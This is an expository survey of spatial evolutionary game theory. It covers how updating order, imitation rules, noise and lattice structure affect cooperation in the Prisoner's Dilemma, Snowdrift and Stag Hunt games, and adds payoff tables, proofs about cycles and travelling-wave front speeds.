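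The exchange continued in *Nature* in 1996, when Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle showed that cooperation at high temptation collapses even without full one-at-a-time updating. According to the textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, cooperation collapses if about 15% of the players update out of sync with the rest. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Robustness of cooperation* (1996), which the textbook cites among its evidence that cooperation is much more robust at lower temptation.

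Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, find two arguments in the replies from Nowak and his co-authors. The first is that the two orders of updating give similar results for some values of b but different results when b is between 1.8 and 2. The second is that discrete time is more realistic for the many organisms that interact in one phase and reproduce in another.

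The two sides largely agreed about the simulations. Both found that imitate-the-best with b above 1.8 gives coexistence under simultaneous updating and universal defection under one-at-a-time updating. They disagreed about how much this region of the model matters. Nowak and May had presented their result as evidence that territory favours cooperation in general. The 0.318 share of cooperators is an artefact of simultaneous updating, but the broader claim that cooperators can survive on a lattice is not, because it also holds under one-at-a-time updating when temptation is lower.

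### Between the two extremes

Real populations probably fall between simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. Saif and Gade studied this range in Nowak and May's setting, with b = 1.83. In each time step, each player revised its strategy with probability p, so p = 1 is simultaneous updating and a very small p approximates one-at-a-time updating. On a 60×60 lattice that started with 70% cooperators, cooperation collapsed quickly for most values of p. Near p = 0.9 it lasted much longer before collapsing, and the time to collapse grew roughly exponentially as p approached a threshold. At p = 0.905 the share of cooperators held steady.

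On a 100×100 lattice, after a million time steps, the share jumped at the threshold instead of rising gradually from zero. Saif and Gade compare this to a first-order phase transition, such as the freezing of water. A statistical test on the distribution of the shares, which should show a dip at such a transition, supported the comparison. Varying the starting share of defectors between 10% and 50% did not change the final state.

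Together with the 15% reported by Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle, this puts the breaking point at about one player in ten out of step. So few players can matter because defection can spread from a single one that misses its turn. When a front row of defectors switches to cooperation but one of them fails to update, that defector touches five cooperators, three in the old front row and one on each side. It scores 5b, which exceeds 9 exactly when b is above 9/5, and every cooperator beside it that revises in the next step will then copy it. This cannot happen when b is below 9/5, which fits Saif and Gade's finding that p affects the final state only when b is between 1.8 and 2.

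Even above the threshold, cooperation on a finite lattice is not strictly permanent. When p is below 1, any sequence of revisions can occur by chance, including a long run of single revisions that ends in universal defection. "Steady" here means steady for much longer than the simulation ran.

In *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007), Carlos Grilo and Luís Correia asked the same question over a wider range of payoffs and imitation rules. They used an 80×80 lattice with eight neighbours and no self-play, as in the b = 1.1 example. They tried ten values of b from 1.02 to 1.7 and eight values of m, and lowered the probability of revising from 100% to 10% in steps of ten percentage points, with 30 runs for each combination. Players made the same average number of revisions in every case.

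As updating became less synchronised, cooperation tended to fall under imitate-the-best and similar rules, and to rise under rules that leave more to chance. Most changes were gradual, but under imitate-the-best the share of cooperators jumped by more than ten points between neighbouring settings at b = 1.15, 1.35 and 1.61. These values lie just above the payoff break points 8/7, 4/3 and 8/5, at each of which defectors gain a new way to spread.

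Testing only the two extremes can also make a result look robust when it isn't. At b = 1.35 and m = 8, the share of cooperators differed by only 0.022 between full synchrony and 10% synchrony, but by 0.231 between full synchrony and 50% synchrony.

Grilo and Correia followed this in 2008 with *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, which covers the lattice and the networks with long-range links from their 2007 work and adds networks with a few highly connected players. An earlier comparison of several updating schemes concluded that simultaneous updating supports the most cooperators, but it used only the best-neighbour rule. With the wider set of rules, less synchrony led to more cooperation in the large majority of cases, and the exceptions were the near-deterministic rules. Their values of b, in steps of 0.1, fall exactly on break points at 1.2,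 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. Under the best-neighbour rule, the results at these values depend on how ties are handled, so the pattern across rules is more reliable than the individual figures.

They also checked whether the random timing was responsible. In a second scheme, all players revised at the same fixed interval, but each started at its own random point in the cycle. The outcomes were much closer to those from random timing than to those from simultaneous updating. The outcome therefore depends on neighbours revising at different moments, whether or not those moments are random. The later review *Evolutionary game theory* adds that the effect can go in either direction in other games, such as the Snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

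### Why the chaos must end

Nowak and May described coexistence in the chaotic range as lasting indefinitely. On a finite lattice, this cannot be literally true of the chaos. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, proved that a run under simultaneous imitate-the-best must end in a fixed pattern or in a cycle that repeats for ever. The proof is short:

1. In Nowak and May's game, with self-play, there are 13 break points between 1 and 2. At any other b in that range, no cooperator can tie with a defector.
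2. Without such ties, the present pattern fully determines what every player does next, and so determines the whole next pattern.
3. A lattice of N sites has only 2^N possible patterns. After at most 2^N generations, some pattern must therefore occur a second time.
4. The same pattern always has the same successor, so from then on the lattice repeats everything that happened between the two occurrences.

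The theorem covers any finite network and any game with two strategies. It holds "almost everywhere", meaning for all payoff values except a set of measure zero, which a randomly chosen value would almost surely miss. The phrase doesn't mean that some parts of the lattice keep changing while the rest settles. The argument also works at the exceptional values if players break ties by a fixed rule, such as keeping their present strategy.

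A 4×4 lattice is small enough to check completely. Wu and colleagues sorted its 65,536 patterns by where they end up and found six destinations: four cycles, full cooperation and full defection. For a 99×99 lattice, the proof allows up to 2^9801 generations, a number with nearly three thousand digits, so it gives no practical idea of how long the wait is. Simulation does. These are the times that Wu and colleagues found on either side of 9/5, in Nowak and May's setting with fixed edges:

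| Lattice | b between 1.75 and 1.8 | b between 1.8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20×20, random start | a few to several tens of generations | hundreds to thousands |
| 30×30, random start | a few to several tens | usually millions to tens of millions |
| 40×40, random start | | no cycle found in 100 million |
| 50×50, random start | | no cycle found in 70 million |
| 400×400, random start | tens to thousands | no cycle found in 1.5 million |
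| 99×99, one defector | | 1,016,833,950 |

Below 9/5, activity is confined to thin lines of defectors between large blocks of cooperators, so the lattice passes through few patterns before one recurs. Above 9/5, clusters of both kinds move and collide, and the lattice passes through an enormous number of patterns first. Collisions are less frequent when there are fewer clusters. In one run on a 400×400 lattice that started with only 5% cooperators, three clusters of cooperators survived without ever meeting, and the cycle began at generation 4.

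The last row shows the kaleidoscope. Wu and colleagues reproduced Nowak and May's published figures for generations 30, 217, 219 and 221, then let the run continue. After just over a billion generations, the pattern entered a cycle of length four, in which 16 separate clusters of six cooperators rotate in a lattice of defectors. Cooperators then make up 96 of the 9,801 sites, or about 0.01, compared with 0.318 during the transient.

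The highly symmetrical start seems to have shortened this transient, although Wu and colleagues attribute the transient's length to it. Every pattern in this run has the symmetry of a square, so an eighth of the lattice determines the rest, and only 1,275 of the 9,801 sites can vary independently. A 36×36 lattice has about that many sites, and a billion generations falls between the times for 30×30 and 40×40 lattices. An irregular start at 99×99 would probably produce a far longer transient.

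The proof shows that "indefinitely" is wrong for a finite lattice, but the 0.318 figure still describes a very long transient on large ones. The wait grows so fast with size that on any lattice much larger than 40×40, a typical random start gives a share near 0.318 for as long as anyone is likely to run it. On small lattices, such as 20×20, the transient ends within thousands of generations. The theorem does not apply to an infinite lattice, where a pattern need never recur.

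Without self-play, the corresponding range is from 8/5 to 5/3. Wu and colleagues found that lattices settled quickly outside this range. They also note that the theorem does not extend to rules that involve chance. Updating players one at a time in random order is such a rule, because the same pattern can have many different successors.

### Mapping the chaos

In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (July 2026), Aydogmus used a technique called damage spreading to measure where chaos occurs across many games. The technique copies a random lattice, flips the strategies at a few random sites in the copy, and lets both versions evolve under the same rule. The "damage" is the fraction of sites at which they differ.

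Two measurements come out of this. The first, the Derrida slope, is the average factor by which a very small difference grows in one step. If it exceeds 1, small differences spread at first. The second is the fraction of sites that still differ in the long run. Neither measurement determines the other, and together they define four regimes:

| Regime | Small differences in the first step | Difference in the long run |
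|---|---|---|
| Ordered | shrink | vanishes |
| Transient chaos | grow | vanishes |
| Sustained chaos | grow | persists |
| Subcritical chaos | shrink | persists |

In transient chaos, a random start contains arrangements that amplify differences, but the lattice later organises itself into stable regions and the two copies converge again. Subcritical chaos is unusual because it can't be detected from the first step. According to Aydogmus, a tiny disturbance dies out, but a large enough one pushes the lattice into self-sustaining activity. He compares this to a fluid flow that is stable against small disturbances but becomes turbulent after a large one.

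In this study, each player plays its four neighbours but not itself, and ties leave a player's strategy unchanged. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + u and the cooperator gets v. Setting v = 0 gives Nowak and May's payoffs with b = 1 + u, and a negative v makes the game a strict Prisoner's Dilemma. A player with n cooperating neighbours scores n + (4 − n)v if it cooperates and n(1 + u) if it defects.

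Aydogmus derives eight candidate boundaries by finding a small arrangement in which a cooperator and a defector compete and setting their scores equal. Three of them enclose sustained chaos:

| Arrangement | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Scores are equal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair of cooperators among defectors | 1 + 3v | 1 + u | v = u/3 |
| A cooperator jutting out from a straight edge | 3 + v | 2(1 + u) | v = 2u − 1 |
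| A fully surrounded cooperator and a defector that touches three cooperators | 4 | 3(1 + u) | u = 1/3 |

Sustained chaos requires u above 1/3, so that defectors can erode the interior of a cooperating block. For cooperators to rebuild what they lose, v must also exceed 2u − 1 when u is below 3/5, and u/3 when u is larger. At v = 0, these conditions hold for b between 4/3 and 3/2, the range in which Schweitzer and colleagues had found cooperators constantly shifting on a lattice with four neighbours.

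For negative v, the conditions hold only in a small triangle with corners at (u, v) = (1/3, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1/3, −1/3). It covers less than 3% of the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs studied, where u runs from 0 to 1 and v from −1 to 0. Most of the sustained chaos occurs at positive v, where the game is a Snowdrift game.

The initial share of cooperators strongly affected where small differences grew. With 80% cooperators, the main boundary was the line at which a single defector can invade, while with 20% it depended on whether small groups of cooperators could grow. But the boundary of sustained chaos hardly moved between starts with 20%, 50% and 80% cooperators. Aydogmus attributes this to the clusters that form and break up during a run, which eventually produce the same small arrangements whatever the start. The equal-score lines come from exact arithmetic. The step from one arrangement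 to a whole random lattice is supported by a close match with the simulations, but is, in his words, "not a rigorous mathematical proof".

Those simulations used 50×50 lattices, with 30 random starts for each measurement of the slope. Lattices of 100×100 and 200×200 gave indistinguishable maps. Aydogmus extended runs to 100,000 steps, on lattices up to 200×200, to check that subcritical chaos was not caused by small lattices or short runs. The proof by Wu and colleagues applies here too, so every run would eventually reach a cycle or a fixed pattern, and "sustained" can only mean lasting at least 100,000 steps. A persistent difference between two copies also doesn't establish persistent activity, because copies that froze into different patterns would stay different too.

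The mathematics behind these results relies on simultaneous updating. Aydogmus lists one-at-a-time updating and chance-based imitation as open extensions and expects noise to blur the sharp boundaries. In the eight-neighbour game, the chaotic range from 9/5 to 2 is also the range in which players who revise one at a time all end up defecting. A map of chaos under one-at-a-time updating could therefore look quite different.

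## Noise, the imitation rule and the choice of game

Frozen rectangles and blinking lines appear only when players reliably copy the highest scorer in view. When players revise one at a time under the Fermi rule and occasionally make mistakes, these patterns disappear. Cooperators can still survive, but over a narrower range of temptation values.

### Fronts under the Fermi rule

Szabó and Fáth plot the long-run share of cooperators against b for both kinds of model, on a square lattice with eight neighbours and no self-play. One curve comes from simultaneous imitate-the-best. The other comes from repeatedly drawing two neighbouring players at random and having the first copy the second with the Fermi probability at K = 0.03. Mistakes are rare at that K, since a player who looks at a neighbour with 0.1 more points copies it 97% of the time. The two models differ in the order of updating and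 the number of neighbours a player looks at, as well as in the noise, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

The noisy runs never froze. Each ended with all players cooperating, all defecting, or a mixture of the two that did not depend on the starting state. Cooperators died out at a lower b than under imitate-the-best. Szabó and Fáth explain that imitate-the-best lets cooperators advance along straight fronts, whereas random updating makes the fronts irregular, which favours defectors.

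On a straight edge at b = 1.3, front-row cooperators score 5. As in the one-at-a-time example at b = 1.85, the first defector to switch to cooperation raises the scores of the defectors on either side of it, here from 3.9 to 5.2. A cooperator two places along the front row from the new cooperator still scores 5, and if it happens to look at the nearer of those defectors, it will almost certainly defect. Under imitate-the-best, it would have copied the cooperators behind it, who score 8. So whenever b is above 5/4, an advance by cooperators at one point gives defectors a chance to advance at another.

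At the lowest values of b, noise helps cooperators by removing lone defectors. Under simultaneous imitate-the-best, a lone defector at b = 1.05 blinks in place, as it does at b = 1.1. Under the Fermi rule, the defector converts one neighbour, and the two, scoring 7.35 each, convert another. If all three touch one another, each scores 6.3, less than the 7 that some neighbouring cooperators score, so one soon switches back. As the group grows and shrinks, it changes shape and drifts across the lattice.

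Szabó and Fáth describe this drift for b between 7/8 and 1, just below the Prisoner's Dilemma range. At these values, even a pair of defectors is unstable. The groups wander at random and occasionally split. When two of them collide, one is likely to disappear, and if groups collide more often than they split, defection dies out.

### The best level of noise

With four neighbours, cooperators survive over a much smaller range of b. Szabó and Fáth found that at K = 0.4 they die out once b passes about 1.073. Under imitate-the-best, small clusters on the same lattice can last until b reaches 2. Yet K = 0.4 is close to the best value for cooperators. The highest b at which they survive falls towards 1 as K approaches zero or grows very large. At b = 1.03 they survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151.

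It seems odd that cooperators should need players to make mistakes. A possible reason is that a defector's advantage on some edges is tiny, while a cooperator's advantage on others is large. On a straight edge at b = 1.03, a cooperator scores 3 and the defector opposite scores 1.03. On a diagonal edge, the cooperator scores 2 and the defector 2.06. The Fermi formula gives these probabilities that a player who looks across the edge copies the higher scorer:

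| K | Straight edge: defector copies cooperator | Diagonal edge: cooperator copies defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.502 |

At K = 0.01, defectors win on diagonal edges as reliably as cooperators win on straight ones. At K = 0.4, defectors have almost no advantage on diagonal edges, but cooperators keep almost all of theirs on straight edges. At K = 10, both advantages have nearly disappeared. This calculation cannot predict the threshold of 1.073 because a real front also contains corners and isolated players.

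Szabó and Fáth also found that cooperation fails at zero noise only on certain networks. A square lattice where each player has four neighbours contains no triangles, because adjacent players never share a neighbour. Cooperators die out as K approaches zero on this lattice, on a cubic lattice and on random networks with few triangles. They survive on lattices where overlapping triangles extend across the whole system, such as the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours.

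Szabó and Fáth explain this with the simplest case, in which each player has four neighbours and neighbouring triangles share one corner. Suppose three cooperators occupy one triangle among defectors. Each scores 2, while the defectors beside them score b, so a defector is likely to start cooperating. It will probably switch back unless the third member of its triangle also starts cooperating, which can happen if b is below 3/2. The cooperators then form a second triangle, which resists defectors as well as the first does.

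Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, found a similar pattern in a public goods game, where cooperators contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally among the whole group. They used the Fermi rule on several types of lattice, with runs of 100,000 Monte Carlo steps. At K = 0.001, with a multiplier between half the group size and the full group size, cooperators died out on the square lattice with four neighbours. On the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours, clusters of cooperators grew while lines of defectors pushed into them, and both strategies survived.

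The honeycomb lattice, where each player has three neighbours, was an exception. It has no triangles, but some cooperators survived because clusters that formed early could neither grow nor be invaded. Frozen patterns can therefore return under the Fermi rule if there is almost no noise and players have few neighbours.

### Comparing rules across whole families of games

The results so far concern one game, the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. With R = 1 and P = 0, any two-strategy game of this kind depends only on the temptation T and the sucker's payoff S. These two values determine which of four games the players face:

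| Game | T and S | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | T < 1, S > 0 | all cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | T < 1, S < 0 | all cooperate if the starting share of cooperators is above S/(S + T − 1), otherwise all defect |
| Snowdrift | T > 1, S > 0 | the share of cooperators settles at S/(S + T − 1) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > 1, S < 0 | all defect |

The best reply in a Stag Hunt is to do what the other player does, while in a Snowdrift game, also known as Chicken or Hawk-Dove, it is to do the opposite. Nowak and May's payoffs, with S = 0, lie on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift.

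Hauert mapped this plane in 2002, with S and T each running from −5 to 5. He combined four and eight neighbours, both orders of updating and three imitation rules, one of which was imitate-the-best. Under the second, "imitate the better", a player copies only neighbours who scored higher, with a probability proportional to the difference in score. Under the third, "proportional update", a player copies a neighbour or keeps its own strategy with probabilities proportional to the scores, so it can switch to a worse strategy.

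In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived mainly in a small region near T = 1 and S = 0. With eight neighbours, this region is roughly bounded by T < S + 5/3, the condition for the edge of a 3×3 block of cooperators to advance under imitate-the-best. With four neighbours, the bound is T < 2 + 2S, the condition for a block to grow at its corners. Outside these bounds, isolated clusters could persist under imitate-the-best, but imitate-the-better destroyed them. With four neighbours and proportional updating, cooperators hardly persisted in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hauert's later tutorial, *2×2 games* (2003), adds that noise in the order of updating tends to shrink the region.

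Roca and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2008 on a finer scale, with T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1. They covered 1,681 games, running each one 100 times with 10,000 players for 10,000 steps. Their rules were:

- imitate-the-best;
- the replicator rule, which is Hauert's "imitate the better" applied to one random neighbour;
- the multiple replicator rule, which checks all neighbours and so makes switching more likely;
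- the Moran rule, which is close to Hauert's proportional update;
- the Fermi rule.

They also compared the lattice with a random network in which each player has the same number of neighbours, which Hauert had not done. Unlike in a well-mixed population, players on a lattice have a few fixed partners, and those partners are near one another. Players on the random network also have fixed partners, but these are not placed near one another, so any difference between the two must come from the spatial arrangement.

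With four neighbours, the random network and the square lattice gave similar results under both the replicator rule and imitate-the-best, so much of the apparent effect of space on this lattice comes from having few, fixed partners. With six or eight neighbours, the lattice had a much larger effect than the random network. Roca and colleagues attribute this to clustering, the probability that two of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. On the lattice, it is 0 with four neighbours, 0.4 with six (a triangular lattice) and about 0.43 with eight. When they randomly rewired 1% of the links, which greatly shortens paths across the network but keeps most of the triangles, the results hardly changed.

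In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only imitate-the-best significantly increased cooperation, and the effect practically disappeared under the other rules. Szabó and Fáth's noisy mixture of cooperators and defectors is consistent with this, because they studied the edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma region, at S = 0 and b only slightly above 1. Roca and colleagues averaged over the whole region, so such a narrow strip has little effect on their result. Hauert calls that strip "small but important", but whether it is depends on which payoffs one expects to find in nature.

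Roca and colleagues present their result as a refutation of Hauert, but they disagree with him less than they suggest. They cite his remark that the effects of space seemed almost independent of "the update rule of the lattice", by which he meant the order of updating. He found that randomness in the players' own rule mattered far more and brought results closer to those of a well-mixed population. Roca and colleagues' objection that his runs lasted only 48 generations is better founded.

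The two studies also agree that the order of updating matters little in most games. Roca and colleagues found almost no difference under the replicator rules and some under the Moran rule. Under imitate-the-best, the main differences appeared in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, where they place Huberman and Glance's example. Grilo and Correia's jumps at b = 1.15 and 1.35 lie outside that region, on the single line S = 0, so they can easily count for little in a survey of the whole plane.

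Roca and colleagues then used the Fermi rule to vary how strongly payoffs influence copying, setting K to 0.1, 1 and 10. At K = 0.1 the results resembled those of the replicator rule. The effect of the lattice weakened as K rose. At low K it was stronger in Stag Hunt than in Snowdrift games, but at higher K it was equally strong in both.

They compare this with a formula that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for random networks when payoffs barely affect copying. A network with k neighbours per player then behaves like a well-mixed population in which S becomes S + Δ and T becomes T − Δ. If players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time,

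$$\Delta = \frac{S-(T-1)}{k-2}.$$

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, S is negative and T − 1 is positive, so Δ is negative and the network cannot sustain cooperation. In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.5, T = 1.3 and eight neighbours, Δ is 0.033, and the network raises the share of cooperators from 62.5% to 66.7%.

### Why space can hurt cooperation in the Snowdrift game

The Snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but a driver whose partner refuses does better to shovel alone than to stay stuck. Cooperators persist in a well-mixed population playing this game, but Hauert and Doebeli reported in *Nature* in 2004 that placing the players on a lattice often hinders cooperation.

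They used payoffs of T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the cost of cooperating. A well-mixed population then settles at a share of cooperators of 1 − r. On a lattice with eight neighbours, under the replicator rule, the share was somewhat higher than this at low r but lower at medium and high r. Hauert's tutorials on EvoLudo attribute the difference to the shape of the clusters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators form compact clusters, which limits their contact with defectors. In the Snowdrift game, players do better by differing from their neighbours, so the clusters are thin and branching, with as much surface as possible.

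The payoffs show why compact clusters do not work. The table gives the extra score a player receives when one of its neighbours changes from defector to cooperator, with T = 1 + r in both games and S = −r in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Game | Gain for a cooperator | Gain for a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 + r | 1 + r |
| Snowdrift | r | 1 + r |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators gain as much as defectors do from having cooperators as neighbours, but in the Snowdrift game they gain much less than defectors. With r = 0.7 and eight neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors scores 2.4 and the defectors around it score 1.7, so the cooperator is likely to be copied. Two cooperators side by side then score 3.1 each, but a defector that touches both scores 3.4 and can convert one of them back. Roca and colleagues describe the same process in their simulations, where cooperators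 start to gather, the surrounding defectors gain more from this than the cooperators do, and the young cluster breaks up.

Rare cooperators face another difficulty on a lattice. In a well-mixed population, a single cooperator always does better than the average defector, because nearly all defectors meet only each other and earn nothing. On a lattice, it competes only with the defectors who profit from it. With eight neighbours it scores 8(1 − r) and each neighbouring defector scores 1 + r, so it does worse than they do once r exceeds 7/9, although a well-mixed population would still sustain up to 22% cooperators at such values of r.

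Roca and colleagues dispute that cluster shape explains why the two games had seemed so different. Nowak and May had found their large increase in cooperation almost on the border with the Snowdrift game, so the behaviour of clusters would have to change abruptly there, although neither the payoffs nor the equilibria do. But the studies used different imitation rules, with Nowak and May using imitate-the-best and Hauert and Doebeli the replicator rule.

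Earlier studies also suggest that the effect of space on cooperation depends on the rule players use to update their strategies. In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli found that space increases cooperation in the Hawk-Dove game when players imitate the best. In 2005, Sysi-Aho and co-workers let players choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them, and found that cooperation rose where Hauert and Doebeli had seen it fall, and vice versa. When Roca and colleagues used one rule for both the Hawk-Dove game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of space changed smoothly across the border between the two games.

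The table of gains is compatible with this. A cooperator gains 1 − S from an extra cooperating neighbour, and this gain shrinks steadily as S rises from negative to positive values. Cluster shape can therefore explain why cooperators do worse than in a well-mixed population in Snowdrift games under the replicator rule, but not the contrast with Nowak and May.

In the EvoLudo simulations, each player cooperates with some probability, and these probabilities evolve. Under simultaneous updating, space again raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lowered it in the Snowdrift game.

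### Proofs for infinite lattices

Simulations always leave open whether a larger grid or a longer run would have changed the result. Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, avoid both problems by proving theorems about infinite lattices. Their players revise one at a time at random moments, copying the neighbour with the highest score and breaking ties with a coin toss. Players ignore their own scores, so a player can switch even if it was doing better than all its neighbours. Initially, each site is independently a cooperator with some fixed probability between 0 and 1.

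Two of their results hold in any number of dimensions and for any size of neighbourhood. If R is larger than both T and P, a positive share of cooperators survives for ever. If, in addition, the payoffs satisfy

$$(N-1)R + \min(R,S) > N\max(T,P),$$

where N is the number of neighbours, cooperators take over completely. The symmetrical statements hold for defectors.

In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.4 and T = 0.8, cooperators in a well-mixed population win only if they start with more than two-thirds of the players. On the infinite lattice with eight neighbours, the left side of the inequality is 6.6 and the right side 6.4, so cooperators win from any positive starting share. This is the clearest disagreement with the well-mixed equation, but it relies on the infinite lattice containing every possible cluster somewhere. A finite grid with few cooperators may not contain a cluster that can start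 the takeover.

These theorems say nothing about the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Snowdrift game. For those, Foxall and Lanchier prove results only for players along a line. With a large neighbourhood and payoffs that reward players equally for differing from each other, both strategies persist, as the well-mixed equation predicts. With just two neighbours each, and R = 1 and P = 0, the outcomes are:

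| Game | Well-mixed population | Infinite line with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | depends on the starting share | cooperators win if T < 1 + S; if T > 1 + S, a frozen mixture |
| Snowdrift, T below 2 | stable mixture | cooperators win if T < 1 + S; if T > 1 + S, a frozen mixture |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T below 2 | defectors win | frozen mixture |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T above 2 | defectors win | defectors win if S < −1; no proof if S > −1 |

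Two adjacent defectors in a long row of cooperators are a simple example of the frozen mixture in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each defector has one defecting neighbour, which scores T, and one cooperating neighbour, which scores 1 + S. Because 1 + S is less than T, the defector keeps defecting. The cooperator on either side of the pair has a defecting neighbour that scores T and a cooperating neighbour that scores 2, so it keeps cooperating as long as T is below 2.

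In the cases where cooperators win, the proof shows that a row of three cooperators has at least a 14.6% chance of never changing, whatever lies outside it. An infinite random start contains infinitely many such rows, so at least one is certain to last and expand without limit.

Whether cooperators survive on the line also depends on the imitation rule. Szabó and Fáth argue that cooperators on such a chain must eventually die out under any rule that favours the higher scorer, because where the strategies meet, the cooperator scores at most 1 and the defector at least b. This holds if players at the border compare themselves only with the neighbour across it. Foxall and Lanchier's cooperators survive because they copy the cooperator behind them, as the rectangles do on Nowak and May's grid. Grid size, run length and simultaneous updating cannot be responsible for this survival.

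### What carries over from one rule to another

The effect of space that is most robust to a change of imitation rule is the increase in cooperation in the Stag Hunt. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, Roca and colleagues found more cooperation in this game than in a well-mixed population under every rule they tested, although the effect was weaker under the Moran rule. A cooperator in a Stag Hunt needs enough other cooperators around it. In a random initial population, the local share of cooperators is above this threshold in some places even when the overall share is below it, and the neighbours of cooperators in those places copy them. These lattices contain triangles, so a new cooperator is already next to several of the cooperators that surrounded the one it copied. It therefore has enough support too, and the cluster keeps growing.

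Some features appear only under imitate-the-best. Under that rule, the border between full cooperation and full defection stayed in the same place whether cooperators started at one-third, one-half or two-thirds of the population. This is because any start that contains a suitable small cluster leads to the same end, and with eight neighbours a 2×3 block is enough. Under the replicator rule, the border moved with the starting share. Hauert's rule of thumb, that the fate of a 3×3 block predicts the fate of the lattice, therefore works much better for imitate-the-best than for rules that involve chance.

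In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators can survive under the Fermi rule when T is only slightly above 1 and S is close to 0, if the noise is moderate or the lattice has enough triangles. They survive over a wide range of payoffs only under imitate-the-best. In the Snowdrift game, whether spatial structure helps or hinders cooperation depends on the imitation rule.

*Evolutionary game theory* nevertheless finds that space favours cooperation at low T and hinders it at high T in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game, under both imitate-the-best and the replicator rule.

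Since the rule matters so much, a modeller needs a reason for choosing one. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) proposes to let the rules compete, with players inheriting their learning rule along with their strategy. If only rules that do not support cooperation survived, it would be hard to argue that networks promote cooperation, however well cooperation does under imitate-the-best.

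## When cooperation spreads as a moving front

A cooperating zone on a grid grows when players just outside its edge copy cooperators just inside, which moves the edge outward. Mathematicians describe the same process with equations in which the edge is a smooth front travelling at a steady speed. The equations have no grid, updating order or random seed, so a front that appears in them cannot be an artefact of any of these. But the equations make assumptions of their own, and for some games their front moves in the opposite direction to the one on the grid.

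The usual equation adds movement to the replicator equation. If u is the share of players at position x who use some strategy, then

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + f(u).$$

The growth term f(u) is u(1−u) times the strategy's payoff advantage at that mix. The diffusion term smooths out differences between places as players or their offspring move at random, and D sets how fast. In the examples below, each payoff point adds 0.01 to a strategy's growth rate per generation. D is 0.5, so a family line typically moves about one site along a row per generation.

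### Strategies that grow from any share

Suppose a strategy grows at rate r even when almost nobody uses it. If it starts in a limited area, its front settles at a speed of

$$2\sqrt{rD}.$$

This is the Fisher speed, named after R. A. Fisher, who studied the spread of an advantageous gene in 1937. Defectors spread through unconditional cooperators at this speed. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, a rare defector earns 2 points more than the cooperators around it, so r is 0.02 and the front moves 0.2 sites per generation.

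The formula depends only on growth at low shares, because the sparse leading edge pulls the rest of the front along. In the equation, the density at that edge can be far below one player per site. A simulation can only contain whole players, so its front usually travels somewhat more slowly than the formula predicts.

Cooperators trail defectors at every mix in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The equation therefore has no front on which unconditional cooperators advance.

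### Two strategies that each resist invasion

Tit-for-tat can do better, because it outscores defectors once it is common enough locally. Defectors also beat a few scattered tit-for-tat players, so each strategy resists a small minority of the other. The growth term is then

$$f(u) = k\,u(1-u)(u-a),$$

where u is the share of tit-for-tat, k measures the strength of selection, and a is the share at which the two strategies score equally. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat wins only if it starts above a. When the two strategies occupy neighbouring regions, the front between them moves at

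$$\sqrt{\frac{kD}{2}}\,(1-2a),$$

so tit-for-tat advances whenever a is below one half, however small its share of the whole population. Every mix from 0 to 1 occurs somewhere within the front. Tit-for-tat loses ground where its share is below a and gains where it is above. The total growth across all mixes, the area under f(u), is k(1−2a)/12, which has the same sign as the speed.

Hutson and Vickers (1992), in *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's*, obtained this speed as a special case of a more general model. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that a small group playing another strategy cannot invade. A front between two such strategies has a single possible speed, whereas a front of Fisher's kind can travel at any speed above a minimum if its leading edge is long enough at the start.

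For a match of n rounds, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 add up as follows:

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3n | n − 1 |
| Permanent defector | n + 4 | n |

In matches of n rounds, tit-for-tat's payoff lead at share u is u(2n−4) − (1−u), or (2n−3)u − 1. The lead is zero at u = a = 1/(2n−3), and its slope k is 2n−3 payoff points. The front advances when a is below 1/2, which holds for matches of three rounds or more. At ten rounds, a is only 1/17.

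| Rounds | a | Front speed, sites per generation | Front width, sites | Borderline cluster on a line, players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.050 | 44 | none |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.029 | 25 | 18 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 0.094 | 17 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 0.182 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1/37 | 0.288 | 7 | 1.2 |

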